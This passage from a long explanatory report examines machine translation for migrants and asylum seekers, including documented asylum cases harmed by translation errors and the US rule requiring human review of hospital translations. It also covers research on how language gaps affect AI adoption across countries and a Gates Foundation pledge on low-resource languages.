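Interviews suggest that migrants combine translation tools with other help. In *Google Translate is our best friend here* (2025), researchers asked migrants in the Netherlands how a newcomer might deal with a vaccination letter, a conversation at the vaccination centre and a health questionnaire. Machine translation was the most common strategy and often the first mentioned, but migrants did not use it alone. In the University of Eastern Finland's *Navigating the Language Barrier with Image-Based Machine Translation*,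 students translated text with a phone camera and, when a result was unclear, switched between Turkish and English or asked ChatGPT. One student always asked a person afterwards about serious matters such as dealings with the police.

Encouragingly, this suggests that the task was part of the reason the museum visitors had no strategy. But these studies recorded what people said they did, not how often they caught an error. Students who read two languages and know whom to ask also have more options than someone who has just arrived in a new country.

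Even a reliable way to check translations would leave some problems unsolved. The Language Interaction Lab interviewed immigrants in the United States about AI health tools and argued in *Better translation won't improve health AI for immigrants* (2026) that better translation would not remove most of the barriers they face. For example, a patient may avoid using a translation app at the doctor's because they do not want to share personal details with it.

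### Aids that fail in the same languages

The aids are also less reliable in languages with little digital text, where people need them most. To explain a translation in writing, a model must judge it directly, and Burkert and colleagues cite research in which models' judgements were least consistent in these languages.

Back-translation avoids this problem by making the comparison in English, but it requires a second translation from the language the system handles badly. Ki and colleagues argue in *AskQE* that a good system is unlikely to hide errors when it translates back, and at worst will add new ones that make users too cautious. This is plausible for Google Translate with Spanish. With a language such as Somali, correct translations could come back as nonsense so often that users would stop treating nonsense as a warning.

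*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* suggests how large this problem could be. Models translated texts through a series of African or South American languages and back. On average, 59% of Gemini 3 Flash's texts were still acceptable at the end, compared with 32% for the next-best model. A single round trip should damage fewer texts, but a user still could not tell which of its two translations caused an error.

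Checking a translation with questions has the same difficulty. The method in *Cross-Examination Framework* (2026), which also compares answers from an original and its translation, became unstable in languages with very little text, so its developers had to use back-translation and ask their questions in English.

Back-translation can also make a poor translation look good. *IndicDBBench* (2026), a set of database questions in Indian languages, found that the similarity between an original and its back-translation depended more on how predictable the text was than on how good the translation was. When a system had left English text untranslated by mistake, the back-translation matched the original perfectly. A person would notice English words in a Bengali sentence, but those words might raise an automatic score.

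### Learning when to doubt a translation

*Machine translation literacy* means knowing how machine translation works, when it is useful and what can happen if it is wrong. Carpuat and colleagues describe common misconceptions, including the beliefs that translation is an exact science and that any bilingual person can do it. Professional translators usually ask for a brief that explains who will read the text and why. People who paste a letter into an app seldom consider its reader or purpose, even though the same error may be harmless in a chat with a neighbour and serious in a letter to a landlord. Few of the British public service workers who used machine translation at work had formal training in it.

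Xiao and colleagues suggest that short games like theirs could teach people about these risks, because a mistake in a game has visible consequences but hurts no one. Afterwards, many visitors wanted to know why translation systems make errors. But the experiment measured only whether people were willing to use the tool again, not whether they became better at spotting bad translations. A lesson that just made people trust translation less could do harm, particularly to those who have no interpreter.

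People can also learn to write in ways that make errors less likely or easier to notice. Carpuat and colleagues describe users who repeat important points and use the same word for the same thing. These users communicate less naturally as a result.

Mehandru, Robertson and Salehi (2022) interviewed 20 clinicians about how they cope with translations they cannot check. One technique doctors use across languages is *teach-back*, in which the patient explains the instructions in their own words, so the doctor doesn't have to read the translation. If a parent mistakenly says she will give the medicine six times a day, the doctor can correct her before she leaves. The answer still has to be translated by an interpreter or the same software, but it shows what the patient understood, which none of the four aids can do.

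## Machine translation in asylum claims, and the US rules on human review

People who seek asylum in the United States have to apply in English. Officials then compare the application with what the person tells them in interviews and in court, so a mistranslation can make an honest applicant look like a liar. A doctor can catch a mistranslation on the spot by asking a patient to repeat instructions, but an asylum applicant who cannot read the form may learn of a mistake only after a judge has rejected the claim.

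### How "I" became "we"

The best-known case comes from Rest of World's *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (2023). A Pashto-speaking woman who had fled Afghanistan told US officials in her first interviews that she had been alone during a particular event, but her written application seemed to mention other people with her. A judge rejected her claim because the accounts did not match.

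In 2020, Uma Mirkhail reviewed the documents and found that an automated tool had changed "I" to "we" in the woman's statement. Mirkhail translates for Respond Crisis Translation, a coalition of more than 2,500 translators who work with migrants.

Mirkhail specialises in Afghan languages, so there is little reason to doubt the error. It is less certain that the error alone decided the case, because Rest of World does not quote the judge's ruling. The article also doesn't identify the tool or the person who used it. AI Incident Database's *Incident 532* lists US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the agency that handles many asylum applications, as the alleged user, but the entry's only source is this article.

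Other accounts of the error differ. On PBS News Hour's *Translation technology jeopardizes Afghan asylum-seekers* (2023), an anonymous translator described a "recent" rejection with the same pronoun swap, but in Dari, another Afghan language. Respond Crisis Translation's *AI Machine Translation Jeopardizing Afghan Asylum Claims* dates the rejection of at least one Afghan claim to "the past year", which doesn't fit a 2020 case. There may have been two cases, or one that changed in the retelling.

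### A father who became a boss

In colloquial Spanish, *mi jefe* can mean "my father" as well as "my boss". When a woman seeking asylum from an abusive father used the phrase, a translation app rendered it as "my boss". Futurism, retelling the story from The Guardian, reports that officials denied her application. She later won, according to Respond Crisis Translation's *The Guardian on Respond’s language rights interventions*.

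The only source for this account is Ariel Koren, Respond's founder, who once worked at Google Translate. The mistake is plausible, and it came from slang rather than a lack of digital text in the language. A current assistant given the whole statement would probably identify the man as her father from the context, while a tool that translates one sentence at a time might not.

### A deaf man and Google Translate

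The best-documented case ended in a court order, though the order was not about machine translation. A deaf man from Mongolia, whom reporters call Avirmed, entered the United States in February 2025 to seek asylum. He communicates only in Mongolian Sign Language and written Mongolian. According to his lawyers' complaint, which Fry (2025) describes, agents interviewed him without an interpreter and tried to use Google Translate to ask whether he feared going home. They recorded his sponsor as a daughter named Virginia Washington. He has no daughter, and his sponsor is his sister, who lives in Virginia.

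Human interpreters didn't solve the problem either, because the government chose unsuitable ones. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California's *Order Confirming Grant of Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025) describes an interview in May at which Avirmed and a sign language interpreter could not understand each other. Officials then gave him a notice, in English, that he had not shown he was likely to face torture in Mongolia. For later hearings, the government proposed an interpreter who did not know Mongolian Sign Language and who, its lawyer said, would "make gestures".

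In July 2025, Judge Dana Sabraw ordered the government to provide a suitable interpreter and repeat the medical and mental evaluations. The judge also removed from the asylum file the records that officials had made without effective interpretation. CalMatters (2025) reported that immigration authorities released Avirmed that month without explaining why. His asylum case was still open then, according to Disability Rights Legal Center's *Deaf Mongolian Asylum Seeker Released from ICE Custody Following Court Order* (2025).

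The order relies on Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, which bans discrimination against disabled people, and does not mention Google Translate. A hearing person who suffered the same mistranslation could not use that law.

### A sentence ChatGPT left behind

In October 2026, a British immigration judge noticed that a witness's letter in an asylum appeal ended with an offer to adapt the text "to a formal affidavit format". The witness had first told the judge that his daughter translated the letter. When the judge asked about AI, the witness explained that he had written it in Arabic, had ChatGPT translate it, and asked his daughter to compare the two versions (Lee, 2026, *AA v SOSHD*).

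The judge criticised the appellant's solicitors for filing the letter without spotting the sentence. The opposing lawyer objected that the witness claimed more about the appellant's political activity than the appellant did, but he did not argue that the translation made the letter weaker evidence.

The case shows that a machine translation with an informal human check can be used at a hearing without counting against the applicant. Nobody at the hearing tested the translation, so the case is not evidence that ChatGPT's English was accurate.

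### Who reports the errors, and how many there are

Most of these accounts come from translators' organisations or applicants' lawyers, who know the cases best but also have a stake in the issue. Respond, for example, argues that machine translation puts translators out of work as well as endangering claims.

Muhammed Yaseen, a translator on Respond's Afghan team, told Rest of World that if people relied on machines, he would expect at least 40% of asylum decisions to be wrong. This figure needs the most caution because it is his forecast about a hypothetical situation, not a count of real decisions. A translation can also contain errors without changing the outcome.

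Details can also change when an advocacy group retells a story. In October 2025, immigration agents arrested a Mandarin-speaking man after a hearing in San Francisco. Mission Local reported that the judge warned him through a "virtual interpreter", which probably means a person on a video or audio link. Volunteers used Google Translate to record his emergency contacts and details for a petition against the arrest. Respond Crisis Translation's *Unlawful arrest of Chinese asylum seeker forced to rely on Google Translate* cites Mission Local but describes a hearing with no interpreter, where the judge used machine translation.

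Nobody has published a reliable count of the asylum claims that involve machine translation, or of those it has damaged. Officials have used machine translation for years. ProPublica's *Google Says Google Translate Can’t Replace Human Translators* reported in 2019 that immigration officials had instructions to vet refugees' social media posts with Google Translate. More recently, FedScoop reported that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) lists a real-time translation tool built with Microsoft Azure as in use, with a start date of June 2025. The Seattle hospital's poor Somali translations also came from an Azure product, but ICE may use a different one.

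Applicants' lawyers use these tools too. Browning (2026) warns that immigration lawyers who don't check AI translations can harm asylum claims and visa applications. A rule that covered only officials would not prevent this harm.

Context's *AI's 'insane' translation mistakes endanger US asylum cases* reports that a Google spokesperson, asked about asylum cases, said the company rigorously tested all 133 languages it then supported. That is reassuring about average quality, but a tool that translates well on average can still get a pronoun wrong in one applicant's statement.

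### Why a small error can sink a claim

Asylum officials usually cannot check what happened in another country, and the applicant's own account may be the main evidence, so they look for contradictions. Koren told Rest of World that officials often point to small technicalities in applications. If officials are this strict, even a minor translation error can decide a claim.

Suppose a man tells an interviewer, "I hid in the cellar until morning," but his translated form reads, "We hid in the cellar until morning." The sentence on the form is fluent, so the interviewer can't tell from the English that the translation may be wrong. The interviewer may ask who else was there and mistake his confusion for evasion.

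Yaseen found that the tools he tested failed on some Dari words for relatives and on military ranks. A wrong rank could particularly harm a former soldier whose claim depends on having served alongside US forces.

Often, only the applicant knows the facts, but the applicant cannot read the English statement. Gabriel Nicholas, a researcher at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Context that mistakes are very likely to go uncaught when the person speaks only one language. Back-translation could help. If someone translated the English statement back into Pashto, the mistaken "we" would probably still be there, and an applicant who can read would see it.

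Clumsy English can also hurt an asylum claim. In a Canadian case, the refugee tribunal treated a letter from an Ethiopian lawyer as fraudulent partly because of its grammatical errors, as Canadian Lawyer's *Federal Court criticizes refugee division’s finding that Ethiopian lawyer’s letter is fraudulent* reports. Machine translation apparently played no part, but a badly translated letter could raise the same suspicion.

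The written form has become more important in the United States since July 2026, because a new rule lets USCIS send applicants directly to immigration court without first interviewing them about their claims. An applicant might have cleared up a mistranslation in that interview, but now a judge may be the first person to ask about it. The Center for Gender and Refugee Studies' *Immigration Equality et al. v. Mullin* lists a lawsuit against the rule as open.

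### The human review rule for health care

American hospitals must follow a rule on machine translation that does not apply to immigration officials. The rule comes from Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, which bans discrimination in health care on grounds including national origin. The US Department of Health and Human Services issued the current version in *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities* (2024).

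The exact duty is in eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations. A qualified human translator must review a machine translation if any of the following is true:

- The text is critical to the rights, benefits or meaningful access of a person with limited English proficiency.
- Accuracy is essential.
- The original contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

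A discharge sheet with doses on it clearly qualifies. A notice about parking probably doesn't.

The rule applies to health programmes that receive any HHS money, according to HHS's *Section 1557*. That includes nearly every hospital, because hospitals take payments from the public insurance schemes Medicare and Medicaid. The rule does not apply to Google or OpenAI as makers of the tools, and it does not stop patients from using an app themselves.

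Speaking two languages does not by itself make someone a qualified translator. HHS explained the language duties to health providers in a December 2024 letter. According to a summary by the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, *HHS Letter Reiterates Expectations for Language Accessibility*, a hospital cannot rely on employees who merely describe themselves as proficient. The daughter who checked the Arabic letter in the British case would not qualify on that basis either.

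The timing of the review is less clear. The regulation lets a hospital use an unqualified interpreter temporarily in an emergency, but it has no such exception for machine translation. But the law firm's summary of the letter describes the review as due "as soon as practicable". On that reading, a hospital could hand over a translation at once and correct it later, as in the emergency department pilot where a Spanish-speaking doctor checked each sheet within a day. That doctor would still have to meet the definition of a qualified translator.

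eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024) uses the enforcement methods of older civil rights laws, including Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination by organisations that receive federal money. HHS's Office for Civil Rights investigates complaints and normally seeks an agreement. If that fails, it can move to cut off federal funding or refer the case to the Justice Department.

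The review requirement was still in force on 20 July 2026. Some states add their own rules on disclosure and review (Mondaq, *AI in Healthcare Translation and Interpretive Services*), so a hospital's full obligations depend on its state.

### What changed for federal agencies in 2025

On 1 March 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14224, which made English the official language of the United States. It also revoked Executive Order 13166, which President Clinton had signed in 2000. The Clinton order told federal agencies to improve access for people with limited English and to write guidance for the organisations they fund.

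The new order let each agency decide whether to keep offering services in other languages. The Clinton order had instructed officials but had never given individuals a right to sue, so revoking it took away no legal right.

The Justice Department then withdrew its 2002 guidance, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *President Trump and DOJ Recommended Agencies Narrow Language Access Resources* (2025). That guidance had told funded organisations how to decide what to translate. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *EO Designating English as the Official Language of the United States* lists the guidance's four considerations: how many people with limited English a programme serves, how often they use it, how important the service is, and what resources are available.

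On 14 July 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi sent agencies a memo on carrying out the order. She told them to withdraw earlier guidance on language access, according to MultiLingual's *United States Justice Department Issues Guidance on English-Only Language Policy*. Slator's *US DOJ Urges Cuts to ‘Non-Essential Language Services’* reports that she also urged cuts to services she considered non-essential and backed the use of AI translation. She wrote that the Justice Department would itself explore AI as one of several "cost-effective methods for bridging language barriers", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *DOJ considers providing ‘English-only services’* (2025).

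The Department of Justice defended the change in *Justice Department Releases Guidance Implementing President Trump's Executive Order* (2025), arguing that the Clinton order had strained federal resources and slowed assimilation. It also took down lep.gov, the government's website on language access. The department's *Limited English Proficiency* (2025) describes the suspension as temporary until new guidance is ready.

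The memo is an instruction within the government, so it gives nobody a right to a human translator and an applicant could not enforce it in court. The National Health Law Program's *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law* argues that the order and memo therefore leave the duties of hospitals and other funded organisations unchanged. The group campaigns for access to health care, but its argument here is sound, because a president cannot repeal a law by executive order and HHS would have to issue a new regulation to drop the review requirement.

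Enforcement is more open to dispute. According to National Law Review's *DOJ Guidance Directs Federal Agencies to Minimize Multilingual Services* (2025), the Justice Department's guidance requires evidence of intent before an English-only rule counts as illegal discrimination. But National Health Law Program (2025) reads Section 1557 and HHS's own Title VI regulations as also banning unintentional discrimination. The difference matters because a hospital that offers only English rarely means to harm anyone. The duty to review machine translations should be less vulnerable to this argument, because compliance depends on whether a qualified translator checked the text, not on the hospital's intent.

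### When a check means no translation at all

The strongest argument against mandatory review is that it can leave people with no translation at all. ACLU of Florida, a civil liberties group, reports that immigration judges have ordered people returned to the countries they fled because they could not fill in the application in English, even when no language services were available. For someone in that position, an application with a few errors may be much better than none. The volunteers in San Francisco had a similar choice between using Google Translate and letting agents take the man away without finding out whom to call.

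Human translators are also scarce. Tarjimly, a non-profit that connects refugees with volunteer translators, received four times as many requests for Afghan languages in 2022 as before. Its chief operations officer, Sara Haj-Hassan, nevertheless told Rest of World that using machine translation without human review would be irresponsible.

At the average speeds in the children's hospital experiment, a translator would need about 5.6 hours to translate a 1,500-word asylum statement from scratch and about 2.4 hours to correct a machine's draft. If 100 applicants each had a statement of that length and volunteers could offer 100 hours in total, they could translate about 18 statements from scratch or correct about 42. Even if they corrected machine drafts, a rule requiring full review before filing would leave the other 58 applicants without a translation they could use. Asylum statements may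 take longer than medical passages, which would make the shortage worse.

A shorter check might help more people. With an hour per applicant, the volunteers could check the names, dates, places, family relationships and who was present at each event in every statement. They would probably catch "I" mistranslated as "we" and "father" as "boss", but could miss errors in other details. No study has tested whether this approach would protect more claims than a full review of fewer statements.

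The health rule could also discourage translation, though its drafters probably did not intend this. A hospital that hands out an unchecked machine translation of a discharge sheet breaks a specific requirement, while one that hands out only the English sheet may break the general duty to take "reasonable steps" to provide meaningful access, a violation that is harder for a patient to prove. A cautious hospital with little money might therefore hand out only English sheets, even where machine translation has done well, as in Spanish.

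The health rule also forbids hospitals from making patients bring or pay for an interpreter, while USCIS requires people to bring their own to asylum interviews, according to a petition by ACLU (2024). Applicants who cannot afford an interpreter have reason to rely on a friend or an app instead.

### Europe's rule for asylum interviews

The European Union's Asylum Procedures Regulation gives asylum seekers a right to human translation in personal interviews, according to a post on Verfassungsblog, a site on constitutional law. Outside these interviews, Austrian authorities and the organisations that advise applicants increasingly use automated translation.

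This limits machine translation when a person has to answer questions on the spot, and allows it for paperwork that someone could check later. It would not have prevented the error in the Afghan woman's case, which was in her written statement. But if an interviewer had asked her through a competent interpreter about the people in that statement, she could have said there were none.

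## Language and the adoption of AI across countries

Microsoft estimates that 18.8% of the world's working-age people used a generative AI product in the second quarter of 2026. The figure was 28.8% in the Global North, a loose term for the richer countries, and 16.2% in the Global South, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%* (2026). People in the South tend to have less money and worse internet connections, and many speak languages that AI models handle less well. In two studies, Microsoft researchers tried to find out how much language matters.

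### English in Copilot conversations

Daepp and Slaughter analysed conversations with Bing Copilot, a free Microsoft chatbot, from April to September 2024, using software to identify the languages. They sampled up to 250 users per country and up to 20 conversations per user, and left out people with fewer than five conversations. This gave them 686,722 conversations by 54,841 people in 227 countries and territories, an average of about 240 people in each.

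They then compared the share of each country's Copilot users who wrote mainly in English with the share of its population that knows English. The share was generally higher in the population in Europe and the Americas, but higher among Copilot users in Asia, Oceania and Africa. Estimates of how many people know English are rough, but the researchers used the higher of two estimates for each country, so they probably did not exaggerate the gap in the latter regions.

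African languages were almost absent. Languages with an average score below about 65 on MMLU-ProX, the exam described earlier, generally appeared less than a hundredth as often as English. Above 65, use rose with the score. The scores are averages over 15 models, so they do not measure how well Copilot handled each language.

The sampling may have produced part of this pattern, because no country could contribute more than 250 users. If half of the users, about 27,400 people, wrote mainly in English, a language spoken in only one country would have less than a hundredth as many users as English, even if everyone sampled there used it. Spanish and French, which have high scores, are spoken in many countries. Daepp and Slaughter describe no correction for this.

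Arabic is a fairer test because it is the main language of about 20 countries, which could have contributed up to 5,000 users. It still appeared less than a hundredth as often as English, so the sampling cannot fully explain the gap.

### Did weak models push people into English?

Poor answers in Swahili or Bengali could lead people to write in English instead, but early chatbot users may also have been the people who already knew English. Suppose 100 of a country's 1,000 people know English. They have better-paid jobs and faster connections, so 20% of them use a chatbot, compared with 2% of the other 900. That makes 20 users who know English and 18 who don't. If everyone writes in the language they find easiest, regardless of how well the chatbot answers in it, and the first group finds English easiest, then 53% of users will write in English, although only 10% of the country knows it.

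Schoolwork is another possible reason. It was the most common purpose for most users in two-thirds of the countries, and its share was higher in poorer countries. In much of Africa, secondary schools and universities teach in English or French, so a student who pastes in an assignment will write in that language no matter how well the model handles Hausa.

But weak models could also help explain why early users were mostly people who knew English. Someone who tried Copilot in Hausa, got a useless reply and never came back would not be in the data, which included only people with at least five conversations. Researchers cannot tell from conversation records whether people switched to English, gave up or never started. The students on Curaçao and Aruba are clearer evidence that some multilingual people choose English, because they mostly used English with AI but not at home.

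Daepp and Slaughter do not claim to have found a cause. By early 2026 the best models averaged more than 80% on the exam, so scores in most of its languages must be well above 65. If 65 is the score at which people find a language worth using with AI, use of many languages should have grown a great deal since 2024. Repeating the study with newer conversations would test this.

### Comparing 147 economies

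The second study, *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025), compared whole countries because conversation records leave out people who don't use AI. It used Microsoft's estimates of the share of working-age people who use AI in 147 economies. Microsoft bases these estimates on anonymised data from its own products, adjusted for differences in devices, internet access and population.

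In 2025, 9.9% of people in countries with a low-resource main language used AI, compared with 21.3% elsewhere. Most of that difference could have other causes, since countries such as Afghanistan and Burundi are also very poor. The researchers therefore adjusted for income per person, electricity access, internet access and the age of the population.

They first estimated the probability, p, that a country with a given income, electricity supply and so on would have a low-resource main language. In this kind of comparison, each of the other countries gets a weight that depends on how closely it resembles the low-resource group:

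weight = p ÷ (1 − p)

A rich country with p = 0.05 gets a weight of 0.053, and a poor one with p = 0.8 gets a weight of 4, so the poor country counts about 76 times as much. The researchers fitted a regression to the weighted data, with the same four factors as controls, to estimate how many people in low-resource-language countries would use AI if their main languages had more digital text.

Without the language gap, an estimated 12.1% of people would have used AI, compared with the 10.0% who actually did. The gap is 2.1 points, after adjustments that removed about four-fifths of the original difference. Misra and colleagues describe the gap as about 20% because 2.1 is 21% of 10.0, with a 95% interval from 4% to 38%. Relative to the 12.1% estimate, current use is 17% lower.

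The researchers also tried three other methods.

| Method | Gap, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted regression (main result) | 2.07 | 0.38 to 3.76 |
| Weighting alone | 2.32 | 0.75 to 3.89 |
| Weighting combined with a separate regression | 1.69 | −0.09 to 3.48 |
| Ordinary regression | 1.88 | −0.01 to 3.77 |

All four estimates are close to 2 points, so a gap is likely, but two of the intervals barely include zero and the size of the gap is uncertain. This is partly because few poor countries have a high-resource main language. After weighting, the comparison group carried only as much information as 21 equally weighted countries. The estimate for 2024 was smaller, at 1.2 points, and its interval also included zero. The study found no clear sign that the gap was growing or shrinking.

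None of the methods can adjust for factors the researchers did not measure, such as literacy and digital skills, which probably both affect AI use. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) puts digital skills at 70.1% in the Global North and 48.2% in the Global South. War and repression, as in Afghanistan and Burma, could also reduce AI use in any language. If these problems are more common in countries with low-resource languages, the true effect of language is smaller than 2 points.

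### Angola and Chad as high-resource countries

The way the study classes countries could bias the result in the other direction. It used GPT-5 to identify each country's dominant language from the CIA World Factbook, then classed the country by how much digital text exists in that language. It classed Angola, Chad and the Democratic Republic of the Congo as high-resource, presumably because their official languages include Portuguese or French.

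This is reasonable for many people in Angola, where Portuguese is widely spoken at home, but much less so in Chad, where few people speak French well. The sorting was also inconsistent. Côte d'Ivoire was classified as low-resource and Benin as high-resource, although French is the official language of both.

These labels matter because of the weighting. Chad closely resembles the low-resource countries in income and electricity, so it should count heavily in the comparison group. If few people there use AI because models handle their languages badly, including Chad lowers the comparison group's use and makes the language gap look smaller. Misra and colleagues report that other ways of sorting countries gave similar or larger gaps, which suggests the labels did not create the result.

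A better study would compare people instead of countries. In Chad, for example, researchers could compare AI use between people who read French and people with similar incomes and schooling who don't.

### Growth in South Korea and Japan

If language holds back the use of AI, more people should use it when models improve in their language. Microsoft's reports cite South Korea and Japan as examples. The table shows the percentage of working-age people who used AI.

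| Place | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 | Growth over the period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 30.7 | 37.1 | 40.6 | 32% |
| Japan | 19.1 | 22.5 | 24.7 | 29% |
| United States | 28.3 | 31.3 | 33.0 | 17% |
| Global North | 24.7 | 27.5 | 28.8 | 17% |
| Global South | 14.1 | 15.4 | 16.2 | 15% |

Models improved in Japanese. According to Microsoft, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 70% on an English exam and 50% on its Japanese version in 2023. In 2025, GPT-5 scored 85% in English and 87% in Japanese on a harder exam. The company also reports that use of ChatGPT surged in South Korea after the release of GPT-5, which was much better in Korean than earlier models.

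Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption 2025* credits government policy and popular new features as well as better Korean. Its chart of Japan's growth marks the launch of GPT-4o's image generator, which could attract people whatever language they speak.

AI use grew at similar rates in other countries without an obvious improvement in how well models handle their languages. Between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, the share of people using AI rose by 25.7% in El Salvador and 24.6% in Russia, where models already handled the main language well. It rose by 24.8% in Cambodia, which Misra and colleagues class as low-resource. It rose by more than 30% in Thailand, Mongolia and Laos, but the exam that Microsoft cites as evidence of better language skills does not include Thai, Mongolian or Lao.

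Comparisons of growth between countries also depend on whether it is measured in percentage points or in proportion to the starting share of users. In the first quarter of 2026, the share rose by 3.4 points in Japan and 3.8 in English-speaking Ireland, but Ireland started with more than twice Japan's share, so its proportional growth was much lower. The gap between North and South widened from 10.6 to 12.6 points over the period in the table, although use grew almost as fast proportionally in the South.

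These figures are consistent with the idea that better language skills helped in South Korea and Japan, but they do not measure how much. They are also weak evidence about low-resource languages, because Misra and colleagues class Korean as mid-resource and Japanese as high-resource.

Daepp and Slaughter suggest that a better test would treat the release of an improved model as a natural experiment. Suppose people in South Korea have 1,000 conversations a day in Korean and 200 in English before a release, and 1,500 and 240 afterwards. English use has grown by 20%, perhaps because of publicity and new features. If those also raised Korean use by 20%, it would have grown to 1,200, so the other 300 conversations may be due to the model's better Korean. Researchers would also have to check how many of the 300 came from people who had previously written in English, since these people switched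 languages rather than starting to use AI.

### Is more training data the only remedy?

Misra and colleagues argue that "the only solution is to build high-quality training datasets for low-resource languages", though their study did not compare remedies. They are partly right, since a model cannot learn a language without examples of it. But other approaches can also help people who speak a language with little text, and some of these need less new data or a different kind.

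Translation can reduce the need for training data in each language. In Mitra and Agrawal's experiment, the small model Qwen3-4B did much better on Urdu and Yoruba questions when they were translated into English. An assistant that is weak in Yoruba could therefore improve with a good translator instead of more training in Yoruba. The translator would still need Yoruba data, but one translator can serve many assistants. Where translation is poor, as it was for Somali at the Seattle hospital, this approach fails and the need for data remains.

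Voice assistants can help people who cannot read. Most adults in Somalia cannot read and write, so even a perfect written assistant would exclude them. A voice assistant must be trained on recordings of people speaking, including speakers of different dialects, and collecting more text from the web would not provide these. *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets* (Pollard, 2026, Associated Press) reports that Google is funding Project Vaani, which aims to collect more than 150,000 hours of speech from every district in India.

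Local developers need data too, but they can make better use of what exists. The Indian model Sarvam-1 uses fewer tokens for Hindi than GPT-5, which makes the same conversation cheaper to run. Local developers may also know which expressions a model is likely to get wrong. Pollard describes a Gates Foundation warning that a model could translate a pregnant Malawian woman's words for "my water has broken" as "I've thrown away water". A clinic worker who speaks the language could quickly spot that error, which a translated school exam would probably not reveal.

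Companies could also give people better models. The strongest models perform worse in Yoruba than in English, but the gap is far smaller than it is for small models, so a Yoruba speaker on a free service that uses a small model would benefit immediately from access to a stronger one.

Solving the language problem completely would still leave most of the difference in AI use between countries. Misra and colleagues estimate that it would raise use in low-resource-language countries from 10.0% to 12.1%, compared with 21.3% elsewhere. Microsoft's report on the first quarter of 2026 attributes the widening gap between North and South to unreliable electricity, poor internet access and a lack of digital skills. Country averages also don't show how much the benefit of better language support would vary between people. It would do little for someone without a working phone, but could matter much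 more to someone who speaks only Hausa and has a phone and a connection.

### A five-year promise on languages

On 21 September 2026, the Gates Foundation published a joint commitment to improve AI in languages that current models serve badly. Its text, Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, sets the goal that within five years an estimated 3.4 billion people will be able to use AI tools "in their own language and voice". The signatories plan to work on four things:

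- language data that any developer can use under an open licence
- tests that measure progress towards the goal
- models and applications built with the data
- ways to reach people safely, with protection for their privacy and control over their data

The Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026) gives the number of signatories as 60 but lists 61 names. They include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and Nvidia, as well as African and Indian language groups such as Masakhane and AI4Bharat, Senegal's ministry for digital affairs, and an archbishop. The OpenAI Foundation signed, but the list does not name the OpenAI company separately. Meta and Alibaba are not on the list. They make Llama and Qwen, open models whose smaller versions have done poorly in low-resource languages.

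The commitment names no languages, sets no target scores and gives no budget for any signatory. The coalition plans to work out its structure and governance over the coming year. According to Pollard, a secretariat will track what each signatory has committed to, and the Gates Foundation may nudge partners to fill gaps. The week before, the foundation announced $1 billion for AI projects in health, education and farming, but that money is not specifically for languages.

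Outsiders will be able to check whether the coalition releases the data it promised, whether the licence lets anyone use it, and whether the tests cover languages such as Hausa and Khmer. It will be harder to tell whether companies train their models on the data, because they seldom publish full lists of what they use. CODI, a coalition for a multilingual internet that signed the commitment, has called on the developers involved to test their systems on low-resource languages. If developers published those results for every model, including the small ones on free services, outsiders could see whether speakers of these languages are getting better tools.

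Open licences may conflict with the promise that communities will control their data. Once a company has downloaded recordings under an open licence, a community that changes its mind may have no practical way to get them back. The Mozilla Data Collective, another signatory, runs a platform where communities share language data on their own terms, which may be stricter than an open licence. The coalition will have to decide whether open licensing or community control comes first when the two conflict.

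The main goal is the hardest to check because "able to use" has no definition. Alibaba already lists 201 languages for Qwen3.5, so under a loose definition many of the 3.4 billion people could be counted as served today. A stricter goal would specify a language, a task and a pass mark. For example, it could require that speakers of Chichewa in Malawi can ask a spoken question about a child's fever and get the right dose in at least 99 of 100 attempts.

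Not everyone who is able to use AI uses it. If the gap of 2.1 percentage points applied to all 3.4 billion people, removing it would add about 71 million users. This estimate is very rough because the study covered only working-age people and compared countries, not individuals. The number could be much higher if electricity, phones and internet access improved at the same time. According to the text of the commitment, better language tools will not reach everyone without them.
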